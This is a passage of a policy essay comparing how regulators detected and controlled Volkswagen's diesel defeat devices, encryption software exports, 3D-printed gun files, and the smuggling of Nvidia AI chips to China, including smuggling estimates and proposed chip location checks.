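| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5–20 times the limit |
| BMW | No result | At or below the limit, except about 10 times in the hills |

The difference was far too large for the test conditions to explain. The equipment and two occupants made the Jetta about 9% heavier than its official test weight, which could hardly produce a fifteenfold excess. None of the cars showed a fault code. The engines were already warm, which should have made the road results better than those of a laboratory test with a cold start. One route closely followed the Los Angeles streets that regulators used to develop the official driving pattern, and the Jetta failed there too.

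Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars and warned against drawing general conclusions from them. Their measurements showed that something was wrong with the Volkswagens but not that anybody had cheated. An easier road test might have missed the problem, because the Passat's emissions fell below the limit on flat stretches of the Seattle trip with cruise control on.

### From the study to an admission

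The EPA and California's regulator began investigating in May 2014, when the study came out. Grundler said that Volkswagen gave California various plausible explanations for the results, involving chemistry, temperature and sensors. In December 2014 the company began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars to install new software that it said would solve the problem.

Volkswagen also used software updates to hide the fraud better. Criminal charges reported by DieselNet allege that in 2014 its engineers added the steering-wheel check, which made the cars better at recognising a test, and sent it to existing cars as an update. A recall relies on the maker to write an honest repair, so a dishonest maker can use it to make detection harder.

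Starting in May 2015, California tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, as it had told Volkswagen it would, and found only a limited improvement. In August the two regulators told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions. On September 3 the company admitted that it had installed a defeat device. On September 18, sixteen months after the study, the EPA issued a formal notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars.

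Inspection found the excess pollution and showed that the first repair had failed. Volkswagen then kept discussing its old cars with regulators, for more than a year in all, and admitted the cause only after they threatened to withhold the certificate it needed to sell the next year's cars. Channel control therefore probably played a large part in securing the admission.

The investigation then spread to larger engines. A letter from the California Air Resources Board (2015) describes new screening tests that the agency ran alongside the standard ones on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg. The EPA issued a second notice in November, and Volkswagen soon admitted that all the 3.0-litre diesels it had sold in the United States since 2009 had a defeat device. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the American total at about 590,000 cars. Volkswagen said that 11 million cars worldwide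 had the software.

### Repairs, buybacks and penalties

Finding the fraud did not make the cars cleaner. California rejected Volkswagen's first recall plan for the 2.0-litre cars in January 2016 because, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*, it lacked enough detail to evaluate the repairs and did not properly address their effects on performance, emissions and safety. Regulators did not approve a repair for the 2009–2014 Jettas, Golfs, Beetles and Audi A3s until July 2017, almost two years after the first notice. A couple of months later, they rejected the proposed repair for Passats with manual gearboxes.

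Owners also had less reason to cooperate than they would have with faulty brakes. The pollution mostly harmed other people, and members of Congress expected a repair to make the cars perform worse. The 2016 settlement addressed this by requiring Volkswagen to offer to buy back the 2.0-litre cars, so owners could take the money instead of waiting for a repair. EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* lists the settlement's cost as up to $14.7 billion, which is almost $30,000 for each of roughly 500,000 cars. In a separate settlement, Volkswagen agreed to recall 83,000 cars with 3.0-litre engines.

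In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It also agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, bringing the total, including the first settlement, to about $19 billion.

The threat of a large penalty did not prevent the fraud. By 2015 the law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 for each uncertified car, or about $18 billion for the cars in the first notice. A likely explanation, based on Becker's account of crime, is that even a huge fine has little effect on people who do not expect to be caught. The consequences also came years after the decision. One supervisor of the early work on the software had stopped running engine development in 2007, eight years before the notice. Volkswagen's history also gave it little reason to worry. When the EPA sued it over defeat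 devices in the 1970s, the company settled for $120,000.

### Making the test harder to recognise

On September 25, 2015, the EPA told carmakers that it would add screening for defeat devices to its usual tests, and California announced similar checks. A regulator can keep a published test for setting the legal limit, so that carmakers know what standard they have to meet, and add tests they cannot predict. Carder and colleagues suggested "surprise" driving patterns, regular changes to existing patterns, and measurements on the road.

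Europe had more to change. ICCT's comparison found that only some EU countries checked cars in use, and that failing such a check had no legal consequences. European officials were already preparing a road test before the scandal, as ICCT (2014) noted in a study of 15 diesel cars. The EU made this test compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in the road test, but the EU later reduced this allowance.

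The EU also introduced road tests for cars already in use. Since September 2020, national authorities have had to check a minimum number of cars on the market, and the European Commission has been able to test cars itself, order EU-wide recalls and fine makers up to €30,000 per car. Previously, the Commission relied on the national authority that had approved a model to take action over it, even though that approval let the maker sell the model throughout the EU.

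After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. An article from the University of Michigan reports that about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory. On average they emitted more than six times the permitted amount. Most of these makers did not face anything like Volkswagen's penalties, partly because they had not hidden their devices and they claimed that the law allowed them. European rules, like American ones, had exceptions for purposes such as protecting the engine. A better test is more likely to find excess pollution, but regulators cannot force a recall if the law excuses the cause. The governments tested cars approved before the EU reforms, so their results do not show how well the new road test works.

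Inspectors can also examine the software directly. Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for Volkswagen's defeat device in 926 versions of engine software, and found possible examples in 406. Many versions belonged to the same models, so the share of models affected could differ from 44%. The researchers also found a different device, based on a timer, in the Fiat 500X. They relied partly on technical documents that car enthusiasts had shared online, which a regulator could have demanded from the maker. Even with the documents, searching for a known trick is much easier than proving that a car's software contains no tricks, since an expensive car can have 100 million lines of code.

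### Why a correction was possible

The Volkswagen fraud was unusually well hidden, but the cars were easy to obtain. The West Virginia researchers could rent them and attach their own instruments without asking the company. If Volkswagen could have chosen which cars outsiders tested, or denied outsiders access, it could have hidden the fraud for longer.

The cars also had registered owners and identification numbers, which made them hard to lose track of for long and let Volkswagen work out who needed a repair or a buyback offer. This didn't work perfectly at first. At the House hearing in October 2015, a congressman who had bought a used 2012 Passat said that neither he nor the previous owner had received a notice, and that he had struggled to find out whether his car was affected.

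Volkswagen could afford the buybacks, and the courts could reach its American business, so Shavell's problem of a wrongdoer too poor to pay for the harm mattered much less than usual. The company also wanted to keep selling cars in the United States. A manufacturer that was about to close, or had no new models to certify, would have had far less reason to admit what it had done.

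## Export controls on encryption software and gun files

Regulators could trace Volkswagen's cars because each one had an owner and an identification number, but a computer file has neither. The United States spent decades limiting exports of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The limits became much harder to enforce once encryption was software that anyone could copy.

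After the Second World War, nearly all the buyers of encryption equipment were governments and armies, so the United States put it on its munitions list with weapons. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005), a company had to apply to the State Department for each export and name the product and the final customer, which firms that sold through resellers often did not know. Approval took weeks or months. For goods with both civilian and military uses, the Commerce Department considered whether a foreign company would make the sale instead, but the munitions law had no such provision.

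Officials checked products for strong encryption rather than for faults. The better the encryption worked, the less likely they were to allow its sale abroad, because the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The NSA hoped for legal limits on such research, but an academic committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers. The government also seemed unable to restrict the use of encryption inside the United States, but it could still control exports, and those controls affected Americans too.

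### Weaker software for foreign buyers

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to speed up export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. The crudest way to break a message is to try every key, and a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work. DES, the US government's standard for unclassified data, used 56-bit keys, which would have taken the same computer 2¹⁶ months, or about 5,500 years. An intelligence agency with many faster machines would have needed far less time.

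*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history that argues against such controls, reports that Apple, Microsoft and Lotus responded by making separate foreign versions of their products, with weaker encryption or none. It adds that many smaller firms could not afford to make two versions, so their American customers also got the weak one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration used export controls to influence what Americans could buy, because there were no limits on domestic use.

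Even a 40-bit key could cause trouble for the NSA if enough people used one. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. Encryption marks a message as interesting when few people use it, but when millions do, the equipment can't sort the traffic and the disks fill up. The agency therefore had a reason to keep encryption rare as well as weak, and what came built into ordinary software mattered most for keeping it rare.

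### PGP

In June 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalls giving it to two friends to upload. One posted it to a network for political activists. The other posted it to bulletin boards and to Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups, and marked the Usenet posting "US only" at Zimmermann's request. The label was only advice and had little effect, though Zimmermann thought at the time that it controlled where the posting went.

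By September 1992 volunteers from around the world had helped produce a second version of PGP, in about ten languages. US Customs took an interest shortly afterward. No shop, shipper or reseller had handled the program, so the government had hardly anyone to pressure except its author, Zimmermann, whom it investigated for three years. In January 1996 the prosecutor announced that there would be no charges over the Usenet posting, according to a *News Release* by Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996). The decision did not settle whether putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it, as an author who had written about PGP complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*. Zimmermann believes the investigation made PGP more popular.

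Meanwhile, Zimmermann had found a legal way to send the program abroad. The State Department had let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing encryption code, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban a book available in libraries. MIT Press printed PGP's source code, the program's text as programmers write it, in a typeface that was easy to scan. The government did not challenge the book.

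Activists did the same with a later version. They bought 12 printed volumes containing 6,000 pages of code and took them to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the work, according to Financial Cryptography (2008), or about two working days each if that is their combined time. The result was a legal international version that anyone else could copy for free.

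### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The department said he needed one for the code, a set of instructions in English and even his academic paper. It changed its position on the paper only after he sued in 1995.

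Snuffle also exposed a gap in the rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. A one-way hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint, and nobody should be able to recover the file from it. Bernstein's code showed how to build encryption out of any such function, but it didn't include one, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely permit. The government argued that code is different because it can make a computer do something. Fletcher replied that code is still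 protected for what it expresses, even if it also has a practical function.

The rules failed largely because officials had almost unlimited discretion in applying them. A 90-day deadline no longer bound officials once they referred an application to the President, and rejected applicants could not challenge the decision in court. A licensing system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and quick judicial review might have survived. Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow and did not treat all software as speech. Judge T.G. Nelson, who dissented, thought encryption code was mainly a tool, since most people want it for what it does and only a few can read it.

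The ruling did not become a lasting precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the lower court, which decided in 2003 that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports that a government lawyer had by then promised the judge not to enforce several parts of the newer rules. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

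### The retreat, and what remains

In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they were also developing versions whose keys could be recovered for the authorities. Industry and privacy groups resisted key recovery, and the European Commission rejected it, saying that it threatened privacy and growth and might not work. The administration eventually dropped the condition, and in September 1999 it announced that it would lift nearly all limits on retail encryption products of any key length.

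The new rules came out on January 14, 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still required a review of products before sale, reports after export in a simpler form, and licences for sales to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern".

*§ 742.15 Encryption items*, published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, still requires a licence to export controlled encryption products to any country except Canada, but most products qualify for an exception. Publicly available source code is not subject to the export regulations, even if its author charges companies that build products from it.

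The one remaining duty concerns "non-standard cryptography", which the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* defines as secret or proprietary methods, including any that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has otherwise published. Authors who publish such code must email the government its web address or a copy, but they do not have to wait for permission. If they sent an address, they must email again when the code moves, but not when they update it there. If they sent a copy, they must send a new one whenever the cryptographic part changes.

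Until 2021, the duty to notify also covered published code that used standard methods. The government expected dropping this requirement to reduce notifications about public encryption code by 80%, according to the *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) from Sidley, an American law firm.

### Did the controls fail?

Foreign companies were selling many encryption products by the end of the 1990s. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong methods, and the researchers judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research. The count shows only that a determined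 buyer could find strong encryption, not how many people used it.

The controls helped some of these competitors. Brokat, a German company, took half of the European internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American firms were also losing sales of banking software.

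A 1998 Economic Strategy Institute study, cited by Kehl and colleagues, projected that the controls would cost the American economy $35–95 billion over five years, but the government dropped most of them before the five years were up. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets, though the controls had done some damage. Customers could not measure the strength of encryption, so they sometimes chose foreign products whose labels made them sound stronger.

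The institute concluded that the controls had made no discernible difference to national security. Outsiders could hardly know that, since the best evidence would be the messages the NSA managed to read. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a scholarly history, concludes more cautiously that by the early 1990s the controls were becoming less effective at preventing the spread of encryption.

Diffie and Landau, two critics of the controls, make the best case for them. They call the government's use of export control "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of cryptography both abroad and at home. They wrote in 2000 that encryption protected only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications. By their account, encryption was also rare because it was difficult to build into a network and because early buyers paid a lot for something that was of little use until nearly everybody had it.

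Anyone willing to install a separate program could get PGP in 1991, while foreign buyers of ordinary American software generally waited until 2000 for strong encryption. I think the export rules explain only part of that eight-and-a-half-year gap, because hardly anyone shopped or banked online in 1991. Even after 2000, email encryption remained unusual. Strong encryption became common when companies built it into products people already used, such as the browsers and banking apps that Zimmermann (2021) lists in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*.

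One lobbyist told Congress that the controls left criminals and terrorists with the strongest encryption and law-abiding people without it. That was true of criminals who were careful about security, but many aren't, and an agency that sifts huge amounts of traffic gains a lot from them. The NSA seems to have changed its mind about this trade-off. From the mid-1990s it moved from delaying encryption to helping secure private American networks, according to *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

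The weak versions also outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers demonstrated an attack called FREAK, which worked because many websites still accepted export-grade keys. An attacker could trick some browsers into using one and then break it.

### Plans for printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by law student Cody Wilson, published plans for the Liberator, a 3D-printed single-shot pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then demanded that the group take the files down, saying that posting them might be an unlicensed export of munitions data. The group complied, but copies remained on file-sharing sites.

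Defense Distributed sued in 2015. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the rules during the case, without deciding whether the files were protected speech. The majority reasoned that anything the group posted in the meantime would stay online more or less forever, even if the government eventually won. It noted that the original Liberator files were still available on foreign sites, which supports blocking new files but is also evidence that the order had not removed the old ones.

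In 2018 the government settled, agreeing to let the group publish its files and to pay almost $40,000 of the group's legal costs. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change on July 31, the day before the planned release. In 2019 the judge struck down the change because the State Department had not properly justified it.

In 2020 the government moved most ordinary firearms from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Another judge blocked the transfer for gun files, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in 2021, holding that Congress had not allowed courts to review such a decision. The Commerce Department's rules require a licence to post a file online if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or milling machine and will produce a gun or its frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun itself. Publishing gun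 files is therefore much more restricted than publishing encryption source code.

States have also restricted gun files. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute them to unlicensed people in the state. Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in a federal appeals court in February 2026. The court set out a test for how far the First Amendment protects a given piece of code, so a file is not protected simply because it is code.

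None of this made the files scarce. Before the order, people could get the Liberator plans from its publisher's website. Now they can get them, along with better designs, from The Pirate Bay, GitHub and other sites. A loose online group called Deterrence Dispensed published plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine that needs no regulated gun parts. By 2020 it claimed thousands of members, many of them in places where making an unlicensed gun is illegal. The orders may have put off some casual users, but nobody has a reliable count of downloads since 2013.

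### Who has to go looking

The encryption controls worked best on people who used whatever encryption their software came with. A few large companies supplied that software and risked losing sales if they broke the rules. Gun plans don't come with people's computers, so everybody who wants them already has to search for them, and removing one website mostly changes where they search. Unlike PGP, which needed only a computer, gun plans have to be turned into a physical gun, so the police can still seize the gun or prosecute its maker.

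An export rule for AI model weights would have the same advantage as the encryption controls as long as only a few companies had copies, but it would lose most of that advantage once somebody posted the weights online. The courts would probably give the government more freedom to require licenses for a commercial product than for publication, but a legal victory can come too late to matter. Bernstein's case lasted eight years, and the government had abandoned the rules he first challenged well before it ended.

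## Export licences for AI chips and the smuggling of chips to China

Chips look much easier to control than encryption programs or gun plans because nobody can copy a chip by posting it on a website. Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Very few factories can make them. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023. The chips cost roughly $30,000 each and a serious AI developer needs thousands of them, so a large order should attract attention.

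A smuggled chip also supplies only one buyer at a time, so b, the share of forbidden buyers who get round the gate, rises gradually as more shipments get through.

### From the factory to the buyer

In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why chips are still diverted. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so a chip can go from Taiwan to its buyer without passing through American customs. The designer also often has no direct dealings with the final user. A server maker builds the chips into computers and may sell the computers to a distributor, which sells them to a reseller, which sells them to a data centre. Each sale is another chance for diversion, and a seller that checks its own customer honestly may know nothing about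 the next buyer.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found traces of this trade in public records. Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain fewer than 450 chips. Public records presumably miss larger smugglers, who would take more care over their paperwork.

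According to CSIS, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly also evaded controls at the manufacturing stage, using front companies to get more than two million chips from the chipmaker TSMC.

### Rules that tightened and loosened

The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's best chips in August 2022. Since October 2022, companies have generally needed a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell China any chip above certain technical thresholds. In October 2023 BIS adjusted the thresholds. It also began to regulate buyers by where they are headquartered as well as where they are located, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. Companies now needed a licence to sell these chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, as they already did to sell to the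 parent.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a framework for controlling advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. Quartz (2026) reports that this created doubt about whether Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, through foreign subsidiaries. BIS did not settle the matter until May 31, 2026, when it issued guidance that the 2023 rule about headquarters had applied all along, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

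Policy on weaker chips changed even more often. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the earlier limits, and China had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for it. The department relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for the more powerful H200 and began judging applications case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Conditions published in the Federal Register require the recipient to check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more capable than the application states. The test is a product inspection that supports a control on distribution.

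By late November 2026, American companies had approval to sell about 880,000 of these less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to the Associated Press's *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The Pentagon has linked some of the buyers to the Chinese military. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under licence.

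NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that on November 16 BIS announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting banned chips in foreign data centres and using them over the internet. Until the rule took effect three days later, they could generally do this without breaking any rule. Data centre operators now have to know who is renting their machines and who owns the renter. Companies that sell access to AI models have a similar problem with resellers.

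### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The largest prosecution so far concerns Supermicro, a Californian server maker. Federal prosecutors charged people at the company with sending $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to a front company. According to the indictment, the front company could not store or use so many servers, and brokers moved most of them on to China. The only definite figure it gives for servers reaching China is $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. If the allegations are true, Supermicro employees were helping the smugglers, and customer checks can do little when the people running them want the sale to go through.

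Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for its sites in Malaysia and elsewhere. Nvidia took an inventory and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 might have gone to China or been in storage or in transit. The Commerce and Justice Departments are conducting a criminal investigation. Singapore questioned a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, but did not find enough evidence to charge her. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

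Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's inspectors look inside some boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China, but said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters about Megaspeed, which would show what the government had told Nvidia.

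Like the opioid wholesalers, Nvidia loses revenue whenever it refuses a suspicious order.

The proven cases are much smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, lists a dozen diversion cases in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It attributes only one of its figures, 1,776 chips from a company called Hao Global, to a plea deal.

### Estimating what nobody declared

Epoch AI measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same number of calculations per second. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and the mostly newer chips missing from Megaspeed count as more than two each. Through the end of 2025, the dozen cases involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for roughly nine-tenths of that computing power, so the estimate depends heavily on two cases that no court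 has decided.

To get from known cases to all smuggling, Epoch built two models and ran each many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. The diversion model starts with the cases. It discounts them because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and allows that as little as half of the Supermicro servers, and possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips, did. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling that has come to light:

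total smuggled = confirmed diversion ÷ detection rate

Epoch's middle value for the detection rate is 25%, which means that every confirmed chip stands for four smuggled ones. At 10% it would stand for ten, and at 80% for one and a quarter. Epoch's main text uses 10–80% as the 90% range, though a note puts the upper end at 60%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch based its estimate partly on rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It sensibly chose these over the lower rates for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a regular chip smuggler can often trace earlier shipments. The diversion model gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

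The resale model starts at the other end, with the sellers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers can therefore advertise:

total smuggled = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share sold through such sellers

In 2024 Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch assumes 38–150 sellers for that year and 20–200 for 2025. The volume per seller is even less certain. Epoch uses a range of 204–12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for the months when the H20 needed a licence. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so 75 sellers moving 1,800 chips each would account for 135,000 chips a year and imply a total of about 165,000. Over the two years, Epoch's model gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval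 of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch combined the two models by averaging their random draws, with more weight on the diversion model. This gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is narrower than either model's own, partly because of the averaging. That narrowing would be fully justified only if the two models' errors were independent, but both include some of the same cases.

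At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch's figures imply that China had legally bought or domestically made roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so the smuggled share would range from about a fifth at the low end of the interval to more than half at the high end. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Two earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to project smuggling in 2025. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

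| Period and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
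| Both years, chips | ChinaTalk: 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| Both years, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Tavenner's article mentions an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which is easy to confuse with ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power. The estimates differ by about a quarter in the number of chips. They differ by about half in computing power because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved newer models. For 2025, Epoch assumes an even split between Blackwell chips and older ones.

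The three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took much of its resale model from CNAS, including its assumptions about sellers. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### What enforcement has to work with

BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. Feldgoise thinks stopping all smuggling this way would be impossible, and that the aim is to find and break up the large rings. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year to cover every kind of controlled export, which is about one-thirteenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

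Smugglers can make a lot of money. Epoch lists one broker, Leslie Zhou, with about 2,000 chips worth roughly $50 million at the manufacturer's price and $103 million on resale. By Becker's reasoning, if a smuggler has a 25% chance of being punished, only a penalty of more than about $212 million, or a prison sentence they feared as much, would deter them from seeking that $53 million markup. The real chance is probably lower, because Epoch's detection rate includes smuggling that only journalists have noticed, and it may be impossible to punish a broker in China.

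Nvidia also does its own inspections, but these are not always designed to detect smuggling. In one case on Epoch's list, a broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed.

### Timing a signal

Several groups have proposed that chips help report their own location. GPS is poorly suited to this because its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative called ping-based verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took.

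No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 5 milliseconds after the server sends its message, the message and reply together cannot have travelled more than 1,500 km, so the chip must be within 750 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than about 17 milliseconds. A smuggler could only make the reply slower. Network delays can make a chip that has not been smuggled look further away than it is, so the servers have to be fairly close to the data centres they check.

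The method shows only that a chip is within some distance, and it assumes that nobody has copied the secret key that proves the chip's identity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, points out that the method also works poorly while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip that doesn't answer may be in China, broken or still in its box, so investigators would have to go and look.

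CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise and two colleagues, compared ping-based checks with physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip. Only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four of the report's criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers also estimated what these two methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would find in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Ping-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every simulated scenario.

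That is strong evidence about relative cost, as long as the scenarios cover the ways smugglers would respond. Each inspection costs money, while a server can repeat a check almost for free. But the comparison doesn't show whether either method would find enough chips to matter. CSET warns that ping-based checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention, and recommends using them to generate leads for inspectors to follow up.

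The total cost is less certain. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, while CSET calls the likely cost feasible but "non-trivial". Even a much more expensive system could be worth having. A hypothetical system that cost $20 million a year and stopped 5% of the 280,000 chips in Epoch's 2025 estimate would cost about $1,400 per chip stopped. The share of chips stopped matters more than the system's cost, and Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

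Location checks inspect chips after sale. Their weakness is a low r, the share of faulty products that the maker can recall, because officials who learn that a chip is in Shenzhen can't retrieve it. The checks mainly help officials control the distribution channel, since they can identify the seller who diverted the chip and block that seller's next order.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for advanced chips abroad. Hoefer (2025) objected in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the idea was not viable and could do more harm than good. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him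 they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, but on November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some data centres outside the United States to use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. That makes it hard to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible.

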